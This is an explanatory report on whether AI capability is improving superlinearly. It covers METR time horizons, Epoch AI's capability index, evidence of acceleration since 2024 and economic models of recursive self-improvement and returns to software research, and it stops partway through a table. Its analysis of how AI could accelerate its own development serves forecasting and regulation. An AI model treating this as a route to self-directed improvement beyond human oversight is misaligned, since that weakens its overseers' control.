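# Superlinear improvement in AI capability and whether regulation can restrain it

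## What superlinear growth means and how AI capability is measured

AI systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems. They write code, run experiments and look for more efficient ways to train the next model. Some researchers think this could make AI capability improve at a rate that keeps rising, because each better system would make the next one quicker to build. People call this "superlinear" or, more exactly, super-exponential growth.

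The claim that AI capability grows superlinearly matters to regulators because laws take years to write and bring into force. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every six months. It will be 16 times higher after two years and 256 times higher after four. If the first doubling takes six months but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the measure will be 29 times higher after two years, which a regulator could mistake for noise around the steady trend, and about 40,000 times higher after four. The claim also affects what is worth restricting. If progress depends mostly on its own earlier results, a cap on computer chips may slow it without stopping it.

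### Two senses of "superlinear"

In the weaker sense, a quantity is superlinear when it rises faster than a straight line over time, as savings do at a fixed interest rate. In the stronger sense, the rate of improvement rises more than in proportion to the level already reached, so doubling the level more than doubles the rate. Savings are not superlinear in this stronger sense, because twice the balance earns exactly twice the interest.

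One equation covers both:

dx/dt = c·x^p

Here x is the level reached, t is time, c sets the overall pace, and the exponent p determines how strongly the level affects the speed of growth. In this example, x starts at 1 and c is 0.5 per year.

With p = 0, the level has no effect on the speed, so x grows linearly, gaining 0.5 every year. With p = 1, the speed is proportional to the level, so x grows exponentially, doubling every 1.4 years. With p = 2, the solution is x = 1/(1 − 0.5t). The first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months, and the third takes three months. At two years, the formula gives infinity.

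| Years elapsed | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.12 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 1.88 | 2.40 | 8 |
| 1.9 | 1.95 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |

Any p above 0 gives superlinear growth in the weaker sense, so growth can be superlinear even while its percentage rate falls. With p = 0.5, for example, the curve bends upward on a chart, but successive doublings take 1.7, 2.3 and 3.3 years. Only a p above 1 gives super-exponential growth. If p is barely above 1, the curve still reaches infinity, but later. With p = 1.1, it takes twenty years instead of two.

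No real quantity reaches infinity, because the equation holds c and p constant, while real processes run into limits that push p down. Chips and electricity are finite, and many improvements have ceilings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of low-level chip code that already runs at 50% efficiency and so can improve only by a factor of two. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a super-exponential equation to the history of world output and got infinity at a finite date. He commented, "It wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big" (quoted in Cunningham, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The equation must stop applying by the date at which it gives infinity. Growth can also be super-exponential without any such date. If a quantity grows 50% this year, 60% next year and 70% the year after, each doubling is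 faster than the last, but the quantity is finite at every moment.

### The time horizon

Applying the equation to AI requires a number for x. The best-known candidate is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

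METR (2026) estimates it from about 230 tasks, which take people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For the majority of tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work against the clock and averages the successful times; for the rest, a researcher estimates the length. Each AI model then tries each task several times, passing or failing on each attempt. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

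probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β is the steepness of the curve and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and the probability of success is 50%. If β is 1, the model's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is h/4. A smaller β makes the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter.

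A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works alone. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster. The model succeeds on about half of its attempts across tasks of that length, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR compares models with are new to the project and work more slowly than staff who know the code.

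The estimates are also rough. Their confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, mostly because the results depend so heavily on the choice of tasks. The curve used to calculate them can also behave oddly. When METR edited the record of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from twelve hours to nine. The model had failed a few easy tasks, which forced a shallow curve. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. In May 2026 METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its results, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

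### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other common measure uses benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers score their models. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different exams. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark equals σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A model whose capability matches the difficulty scores 50%. Many models have been tested on several benchmarks, and those overlaps let a computer find the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. The slopes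 vary a good deal. In Epoch AI's comparison of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of equal difficulty, going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses arbitrary units. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no true zero, so differences between models' scores are meaningful but percentage changes such as "ECI rose 15%" are not. A single score also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on a coding benchmark and fell short on one that involves images.

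### The same progress can be straight or exponential

On their original scale, Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models had risen along a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year. They then matched their scores to METR's results and got a good fit with

time horizon = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

with the answer in minutes. GPT-4, at C = 1.60, comes out at about four minutes. GPT-5, at 2.65, comes out at about three hours, not far from METR's own figure. Adding 0.19 to C doubles the time horizon wherever the model starts. So a straight line in C is an exponential in the time horizon, and the same run of models has p = 0 on one chart and p = 1 on the other.

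Asking whether AI progress is "superlinear" makes little sense without specifying the scale. Super-exponential growth is easier to identify, as long as the ECI rises in step with the logarithm of the time horizon. If the time horizon's doubling time is shrinking, the ECI must also curve upward, because taking logarithms turns exponential growth into a straight line but leaves faster growth curving upward.

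Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that neither scale measures capability itself. The spacing of ECI points comes from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes, and other curves would fit the scores about as well. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, that single upgrade would have added more than all earlier AI progress combined, which is hard to believe. Lewis suspects that the time horizon grows exponentially partly because the time people need rises steeply as tasks get harder for them. This objection seriously weakens any claim about the shape of growth in "true" capability, but it matters less for forecasting when models will manage month-long software tasks, since that requires only the time horizon and its trend.

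### Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

The resources used to train a model are easier to measure on a scale with a true zero. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), so zero FLOP means no operations were performed.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches that level with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Measuring this requires knowing only that two models are equally capable, not how far apart two unequal models are, so most of Lewis's objection doesn't apply. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of matching GPT-2, an early language model, at predicting text rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic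 efficiency, so four times the training compute and three times the efficiency make twelve times the effective compute.

Growth in AI capability can be hard to measure even when it is clearly defined. Ho and colleagues used families of Llama models, which Meta had trained in several sizes by the same recipe, to estimate how much extra compute improves capability. They attributed the field's progress beyond what came from extra compute to better algorithms. Their central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, but the range extended from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall.

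The split between compute and algorithms matters to a regulator because, by the same central estimate, better algorithms alone would raise C by about 0.3 units a year with training compute frozen, more than half the total pace. That assumes algorithms would keep improving as fast without ever-larger training runs to use them in. They may not, since Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic gains were bigger for large models than for small ones. If so, multiplying the two inputs is only an approximation.

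### Good's argument and the gap in it

The idea that AI could speed up its own improvement predates these measures. In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

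Progress doesn't necessarily accelerate when each machine designs a better one. Suppose each machine does research twice as fast as its predecessor, and the first successor takes a year to design. If each further improvement needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the next two successors take nine months and just under seven months, so progress speeds up. If each needs three times as much research, they take 18 months and 27 months, so progress slows down.

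Good needed a further premise about how quickly improvements get harder to find. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers supplied one, the "proportionality thesis", which holds that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treated the returns on reinvesting intelligence in making more of it as an open question. Cunningham and colleagues turn that question into a testable condition that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency must raise the pace of further gains by more than 1%.

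### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

Most public argument about superlinear improvement in AI uses the term "recursive self-improvement", often with different meanings. All of them involve some feedback from what AI models can do to how fast models improve. Two METR researchers say that Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk are among those who apply the term to any such feedback. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and in June 2026 they wrote that AI had not reached that point. Clark has also described a "prosaic" version, in which AI labs' productivity starts to compound.

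In an older picture of recursive self-improvement, a single program rewrites itself. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, calls this the "hard" kind and contrasts it with the "easy" kind, in which AIs replace human AI researchers and build a different, better AI.

These definitions describe different events. Under the loosest one, recursive self-improvement began long ago, because engineers have always used existing technology to build the next generation. Progress might not accelerate even in a fully automated lab, since each new idea could still be harder to find than the last. Growth could also become super-exponential while people still do part of the work. A law that took effect "at recursive self-improvement" would therefore bind every AI company today under one definition, but under another it might not bind anyone until after the acceleration it was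 meant to prevent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, which seeks workable risk thresholds for such systems, started from the observation that people broadly agree on the need for a new kind of oversight but not on what it should look like.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term for technical purposes. They ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without growth in the number of human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. Whether acceleration is self-sustaining depends on how strongly better algorithms speed up the search for the next ones, not on whether people still take part.

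## Whether measured progress has sped up

If AI were speeding up AI research substantially, doubling times would get shorter. In the public record, they have shortened at least once. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, but about every three to four months among models released since 2024. Epoch AI found a similar change in its index. It is much less clear whether doubling times are still shrinking, as self-sustaining acceleration would require, or progress shifted once to a faster but steady rate.

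### METR's estimates from 2019 to 2026

The seven-month figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which also raised the possibility that the trend has been faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) released a revised measure, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

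| Model | Released | First estimate | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
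| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend line became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days (interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. For the period since 2019, it stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. A time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, compared with sevenfold if it doubles every 131 days and seventeenfold if it doubles every 89.

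METR attributes the steeper trend mainly to its new mix of tasks, so the exact rate is unreliable. But the recent trend is faster than the long-run one in both versions.

The estimates of 196, 131 and 89 days do not establish that the doubling time keeps shrinking, because all three periods end at about the same date. A single switch from slow to fast progress in early 2024 would produce the same falling sequence. A line fitted from 2019 would mostly reflect the slow years, a line fitted from 2023 would mix slow and fast years, and a line fitted from 2024 would reflect only the fast ones.

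Part of the speed-up may also come from the tasks used to measure it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted results for 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from three minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Leading models crossed this easy stretch in 2024. METR's newer figures put GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at about five minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7, released nine months later, at about 60, a doubling roughly every 80 days. Between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.5, which came after the easy stretch, the horizon doubled about every 113 days. These are rough comparisons between pairs of models, but they suggest that the easy stretch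 exaggerated a real speed-up, since 113 days is still far below 196.

The small number of tasks makes individual scores unreliable. *How to game the METR plot* objects that people were drawing conclusions about the race between countries and companies from about 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, passed around 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and none lasting two to four. METR's curve could not drop that sharply, so it put the 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model passed more than half of tasks of that length. This is a good reason not to rank two models released in the same month, but it matters less for a trend fitted over years and many models.

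Long tasks cause a more serious problem because the newest estimates depend on them. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated how long the other 26 would take. If all the estimated task times are too high by the same factor, the doubling time is still right even though the level is wrong. If they are too high by a larger factor for the longest tasks, recent growth will look faster than it was.

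By early 2026 the best models were passing nearly every task, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged task set as almost saturated. METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the point where its estimates stop being reliable. As of August it had no estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. So in the spring of 2026, just as the argument about acceleration became heated, the public series lost most of its ability to distinguish between the best models.

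METR published its next measurement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. That fits fast growth with a constant doubling time at least as well as growth with a shrinking one. Kinniment and colleagues warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

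### Epoch AI's test of four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful public attempt to settle the question. It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Because the time horizon is on a logarithmic scale, an upward bend in any of the four measures is a real acceleration.

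Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used one line for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third was a line that could break at whichever date best fit the data. The other five curved upward throughout, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

A flexible curve can always fit past data closely, so Epoch AI judged each curve by how well it predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models only (for the time horizon, those up to January 2024), measured the error in the curve's predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether dropping observations changed the ranking, and prepared the data in four ways because a burst of minor releases could be mistaken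 for faster progress.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration relative to a single line fitted from 2023. Across those three, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, and another to all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

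That result favours a one-off change, and the obvious candidate is the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Around the same time, AI companies began to use more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and to let models spend more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of these changes. None of them required AI to do the research. If the faster trend came from rapidly shifting computing power into reinforcement learning, it could fade once that training takes up most of the computing budget.

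But the two-line model did not outperform the alternatives by enough to rule them out. On each individual measure, several of the curves that keep bending upward fit about as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models taking that benchmark get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest change. Still, the exception makes it harder to treat the other three measures as a reading of AI capability in general, because they concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

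### One step up or a rate that keeps rising

A one-time shift to faster exponential growth and a continuing acceleration can look the same for years. For example, in one model of progress, the time horizon doubles every four months indefinitely. In another, the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Months elapsed | Growth with steady doublings | Growth with shrinking doublings |
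| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 8 times | 6 times |
| 24 | 64 times | 74 times |
| 36 | 512 times | about 4,300 times |
| 48 | 4,096 times | over a billion times |

The two curves stay within about 25% of each other for the first two years, which is roughly how long the faster trend has lasted. That gap is far inside METR's usual confidence intervals. The reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches the conclusion in its title, and adds that its own error ranges are too narrow because it treats the human task times as exact.

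In its original paper, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. However, that comparison ran only to March 2025, so it included few reasoning models and provides little evidence about later progress.

Some people expect the time horizon to grow super-exponentially whatever happens to the pace of research. They argue that once an AI has learned the planning and error correction needed for tasks of several weeks, it should be able to handle tasks of several months too. A reader of Benjamin Todd's newsletter objected that a junior developer who can finish multi-week features isn't necessarily ready to guide the development of a program with a million lines of code. The comparison with people doesn't settle what AI will do, but it gives a reason to doubt that super-exponential growth is inevitable.

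In the spring of 2026, the debate over whether progress had sped up centered on one model, Mythos, which came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.6. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that outside estimates put Mythos on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two. He guessed that the results differed because Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model has to carry out a series of actions. He thought the likeliest explanations for the apparent jump were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run that the company could not keep repeating. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Opus 4.6, which suggests that it is about five times as large.

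Todd proposed that Mythos would also represent six months of progress in two months if it could do tasks of about six hours at 80% reliability. A chart reproduced in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* shows four hours for Mythos at that reliability, compared with about one hour for Opus 4.6. This is less than Todd's six hours but still well above the earlier trend. A single point above the trend could be the start of a permanent acceleration, or it could come from a lucky result or a big training run. The blogger Zvi believes that acceleration is under way, but he accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone are consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. His confidence comes from unreleased models, which are the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October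 2026* (2026).

### Reliability and messier work

A 50% success rate is a low standard for most jobs, and horizons at 80% are much shorter. The forum user tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes at 80% and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%. Todd gives Opus 4.6 about one hour at 80% and 14 hours at 50%, a fourteenfold gap compared with GPT-5's fivefold gap.

The widening may come partly from how the curve is fitted. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), explains that METR's curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit a model's high and low success rates separately. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, on which it succeeds 20% of the time, the curve becomes shallower and the model's 80% horizon can fall, even though the model hasn't become worse at anything.

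The reanalysis of METR's trajectories estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high. METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but tasks of equal length vary a great deal in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. A tenfold error matters a lot to anyone deciding what work to give an AI, but it hardly affects the measurement of acceleration, because it shifts every model's score by a similar factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. The reanalysis finds that the error moves forecast dates by no more than about a year.

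METR's tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work, because they come with full instructions and a program can score the results. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Naam compares benchmark extrapolations with figures from real research inside two companies, where AI reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The extrapolations gave task lengths 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. He also argues that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. That would be a more serious problem for the benchmark, because it concerns the rate of progress as well as the level. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that AI's success rate on research tasks of two to four hours,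 though still well below 80%, doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October.

Models do similarly poorly on tasks that call for judgement. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

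Poor performance today doesn't rule out fast improvement, but there is no long data series for judgement like the one for code. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) looked for trends beyond software, using benchmarks that included self-driving and the operation of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends at very different levels, though the data were often weaker. The bias towards checkable tasks therefore limits the finding. Progress has sped up in programming and mathematics, but there is no good evidence either way for work that is hard to check.

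### Discoveries outside the benchmarks

Benchmarks can also mislead because companies train for them. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) therefore used public records of new results to measure whether their rate had changed since January.

The pace of discovery had changed most for security flaws in software. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed nine vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in 2026 by late June. The count for OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, rose from six in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August, and AI found at least 18 of the 39. Microsoft's count was running at about 2.5 times the 2025 rate, though the company credited AI in only 1.3% of entries.

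These counts partly reflect how hard people are looking. Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in free use of Mythos for finding and fixing flaws. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities disclosed rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number that attackers are known to have used rose by 10%. Attackers can start using a vulnerability months or years after it is disclosed, so growth in known attacks may yet catch up.

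METR thought progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but found this hard to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers almost doubled between January and July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Lists of open problems are a better measure, though most are too short to show a trend. On the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 problems, just under two a year were solved from 2019 to 2025, and in 2026 AI helped to settle one problem and half of another. The much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős lacks a reliable baseline. Its maintainers changed 111 entries from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

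By the autumn, these doubts about mathematics looked dated. On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 long-standing problems, all from one unreleased model. Of these problems, 90 were among the top 500 open problems on one ranking, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi). On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) points out that the headline news in mid-2025 had been AI matching the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

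Such a surge in solved problems cannot be noise or a quirk of a fitted curve, but it is a surge in output, which can jump while capability grows steadily. If most famous problems lie within a fairly narrow band of difficulty, a steadily improving series of models will solve almost none of them for years, then many within months, then fewer once only the hardest remain. Effort also changed. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* points out that the company has not released data on which ones the model failed. That data would help to show how difficulty affects success, and so how much better the model is than its predecessors.

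METR's third group, optimisation, is closest to AI research because it consists of making known procedures faster or more accurate. METR found no clear acceleration across seven series. The chess program Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, with none of the gain credited to AI. In the nanoGPT contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. METR counted five contributions from AI, which together made up a fairly small share of the progress. An AI system set a record for training an image classifier, cutting the time by about 23%, but human entrants had made equally large gains before.

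One of the seven series, the exponent that describes how the work of multiplying two large matrices grows with their size, has since fallen sharply. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.371. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large. Nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice, so it is more a mathematical discovery than a cheaper way to train AI. METR was puzzled that the other series had moved so little, given how often AI companies announce efficiency gains made with their own tools. METR considers it plausible that the companies are finding such gains at an increasing rate and keeping them private.

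## How AI that improves AI could make growth accelerate

Past trends cannot show whether AI progress will keep accelerating by itself, because AI companies have been adding staff and chips all along, which also speeds up progress. To separate the causes, researchers need a model of how research produces better algorithms and how better algorithms help research. Most researchers start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth.

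### The research equation

Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant that only sets the units, the Jones equation is

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and R is research effort, which for now means the number of human researchers.

The exponent λ determines how much extra researchers help. If λ were 1, twice as many people would improve algorithms twice as fast. Economists usually put it below 1, because people working on the same problems duplicate each other's efforts. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up improvement by only about 50%.

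The exponent β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate g:

g = R^λ / A^β

With β = 0.5 and a constant number of researchers, g falls by 29% each time efficiency doubles. This kind of slowdown is normal. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady growth has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

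AI companies have been supplying that extra effort by hiring. Total staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. As long as people do the research, a company's growth rate should gradually fall if it stops hiring.

### When AI supplies the research effort

Now suppose AI does the research. If better algorithms let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, research effort doubles whenever efficiency doubles. So R is proportional to A, and replacing R with A in the formula for the growth rate gives

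g = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of efficiency now doubles the research effort, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also uses up the easier improvements, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. Researchers call r the returns to software research. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

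In this model, the feedback strength p in the equation dx/dt = c·x^p equals 1 + λ − β, and it exceeds 1 exactly when r does.

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take a finite time, about 15 times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes six months, efficiency becomes infinite in the formula after about seven and a half years. With β = 0.75, r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 11% longer than the last, and efficiency never becomes infinite. The table shows how many years each case takes, starting from a first doubling of six months.

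| Total gain in efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 times | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 1,024 times | 3.7 | 5 | 8.3 |
| about a million times | 5.6 | 10 | 32 |

Reaching the first row takes less than a year longer with r = 0.8 than with r = 1.2, but reaching the last takes 26 years longer. Small differences in r are therefore very hard to detect early on, when they would be most useful to know.

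The version that reaches infinity also assumes that every improvement speeds up the next one immediately, but a company has to train and test a new model before that model can help build the next. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the time each round of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero. Growth that is faster than exponential but always finite is easier to achieve, and Ord thinks economic models have neglected it.

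Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes the delay in his own model. He defines a reproduction number, like the one used for epidemics, which compares how much a gain in AI capability helps later research with how much harder that research has become. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. A gain can be multiplied by this number at most once per cycle, however much research a company does. For example, with a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, a gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year.

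### Fast progress without acceleration

The value of r determines only whether progress keeps speeding up. Replacing people with a much larger AI workforce would raise R suddenly, and the pace of progress would jump whatever r was. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a human one. With λ = 0.6, fifty times the effort makes progress about ten times faster. If r is 0.8, progress would then slow, but it could remain much faster than today for years.

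Burtsev concludes that the speed of progress alone does not show whether self-amplification is happening. In the simplest version of his model, more computing power, money or staff speeds up progress without moving the reproduction number across the threshold for self-amplification. A process that has just crossed that threshold can also be too slow at first to distinguish from ordinary growth.

He also shows that a group of companies can be above the threshold even if each company alone is below it. An advance at one company improves another's tools, and some of the second company's gains then help the first. Estimates for a single company could therefore miss part of the feedback, particularly in a field where staff change employers and researchers read each other's papers.

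### Estimating r from the past

The Jones equation gives a way to measure r before AI has automated anything. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, added research effort must exactly offset the increasing difficulty of the problems, so r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1.

Later work relies most on Epoch AI's estimate, which used data on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled, so r was about 1.4.

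Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked at more fields in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define a software intelligence explosion as accelerating progress with no growth in hardware. Their doubling times for training efficiency varied widely:

| Field | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| Image recognition | 16 months |
| Large language models | 8 months (95% interval 5 to 14) |
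| Language translation | 4 to 6 months |
| The board game Go | 4 months |
| The video game Dota | 25 days |

They gave most weight to language models and settled on an estimate of about six months, because the eight-month figure leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run. They concluded that efficiency had probably grown faster than the number of human researchers working on it. In their model, that means r is above 1 and progress would accelerate once AI took over the research.

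The past may not be a good guide to an AI-run laboratory, though. The number of chips grew along with the number of researchers, so an estimate that counts only researchers overstates their contribution, because some of the progress depended on chips. Eth and Davidson also cite a survey of algorithms across computer science, which found that nearly half of the algorithm families it covered had hardly improved in efficiency over several decades. AI algorithms have improved much more so far, but that may not continue.

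In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden made five adjustments to the computer-vision figure to try to correct for such differences.

| Step | Resulting r |
| --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable, not just cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
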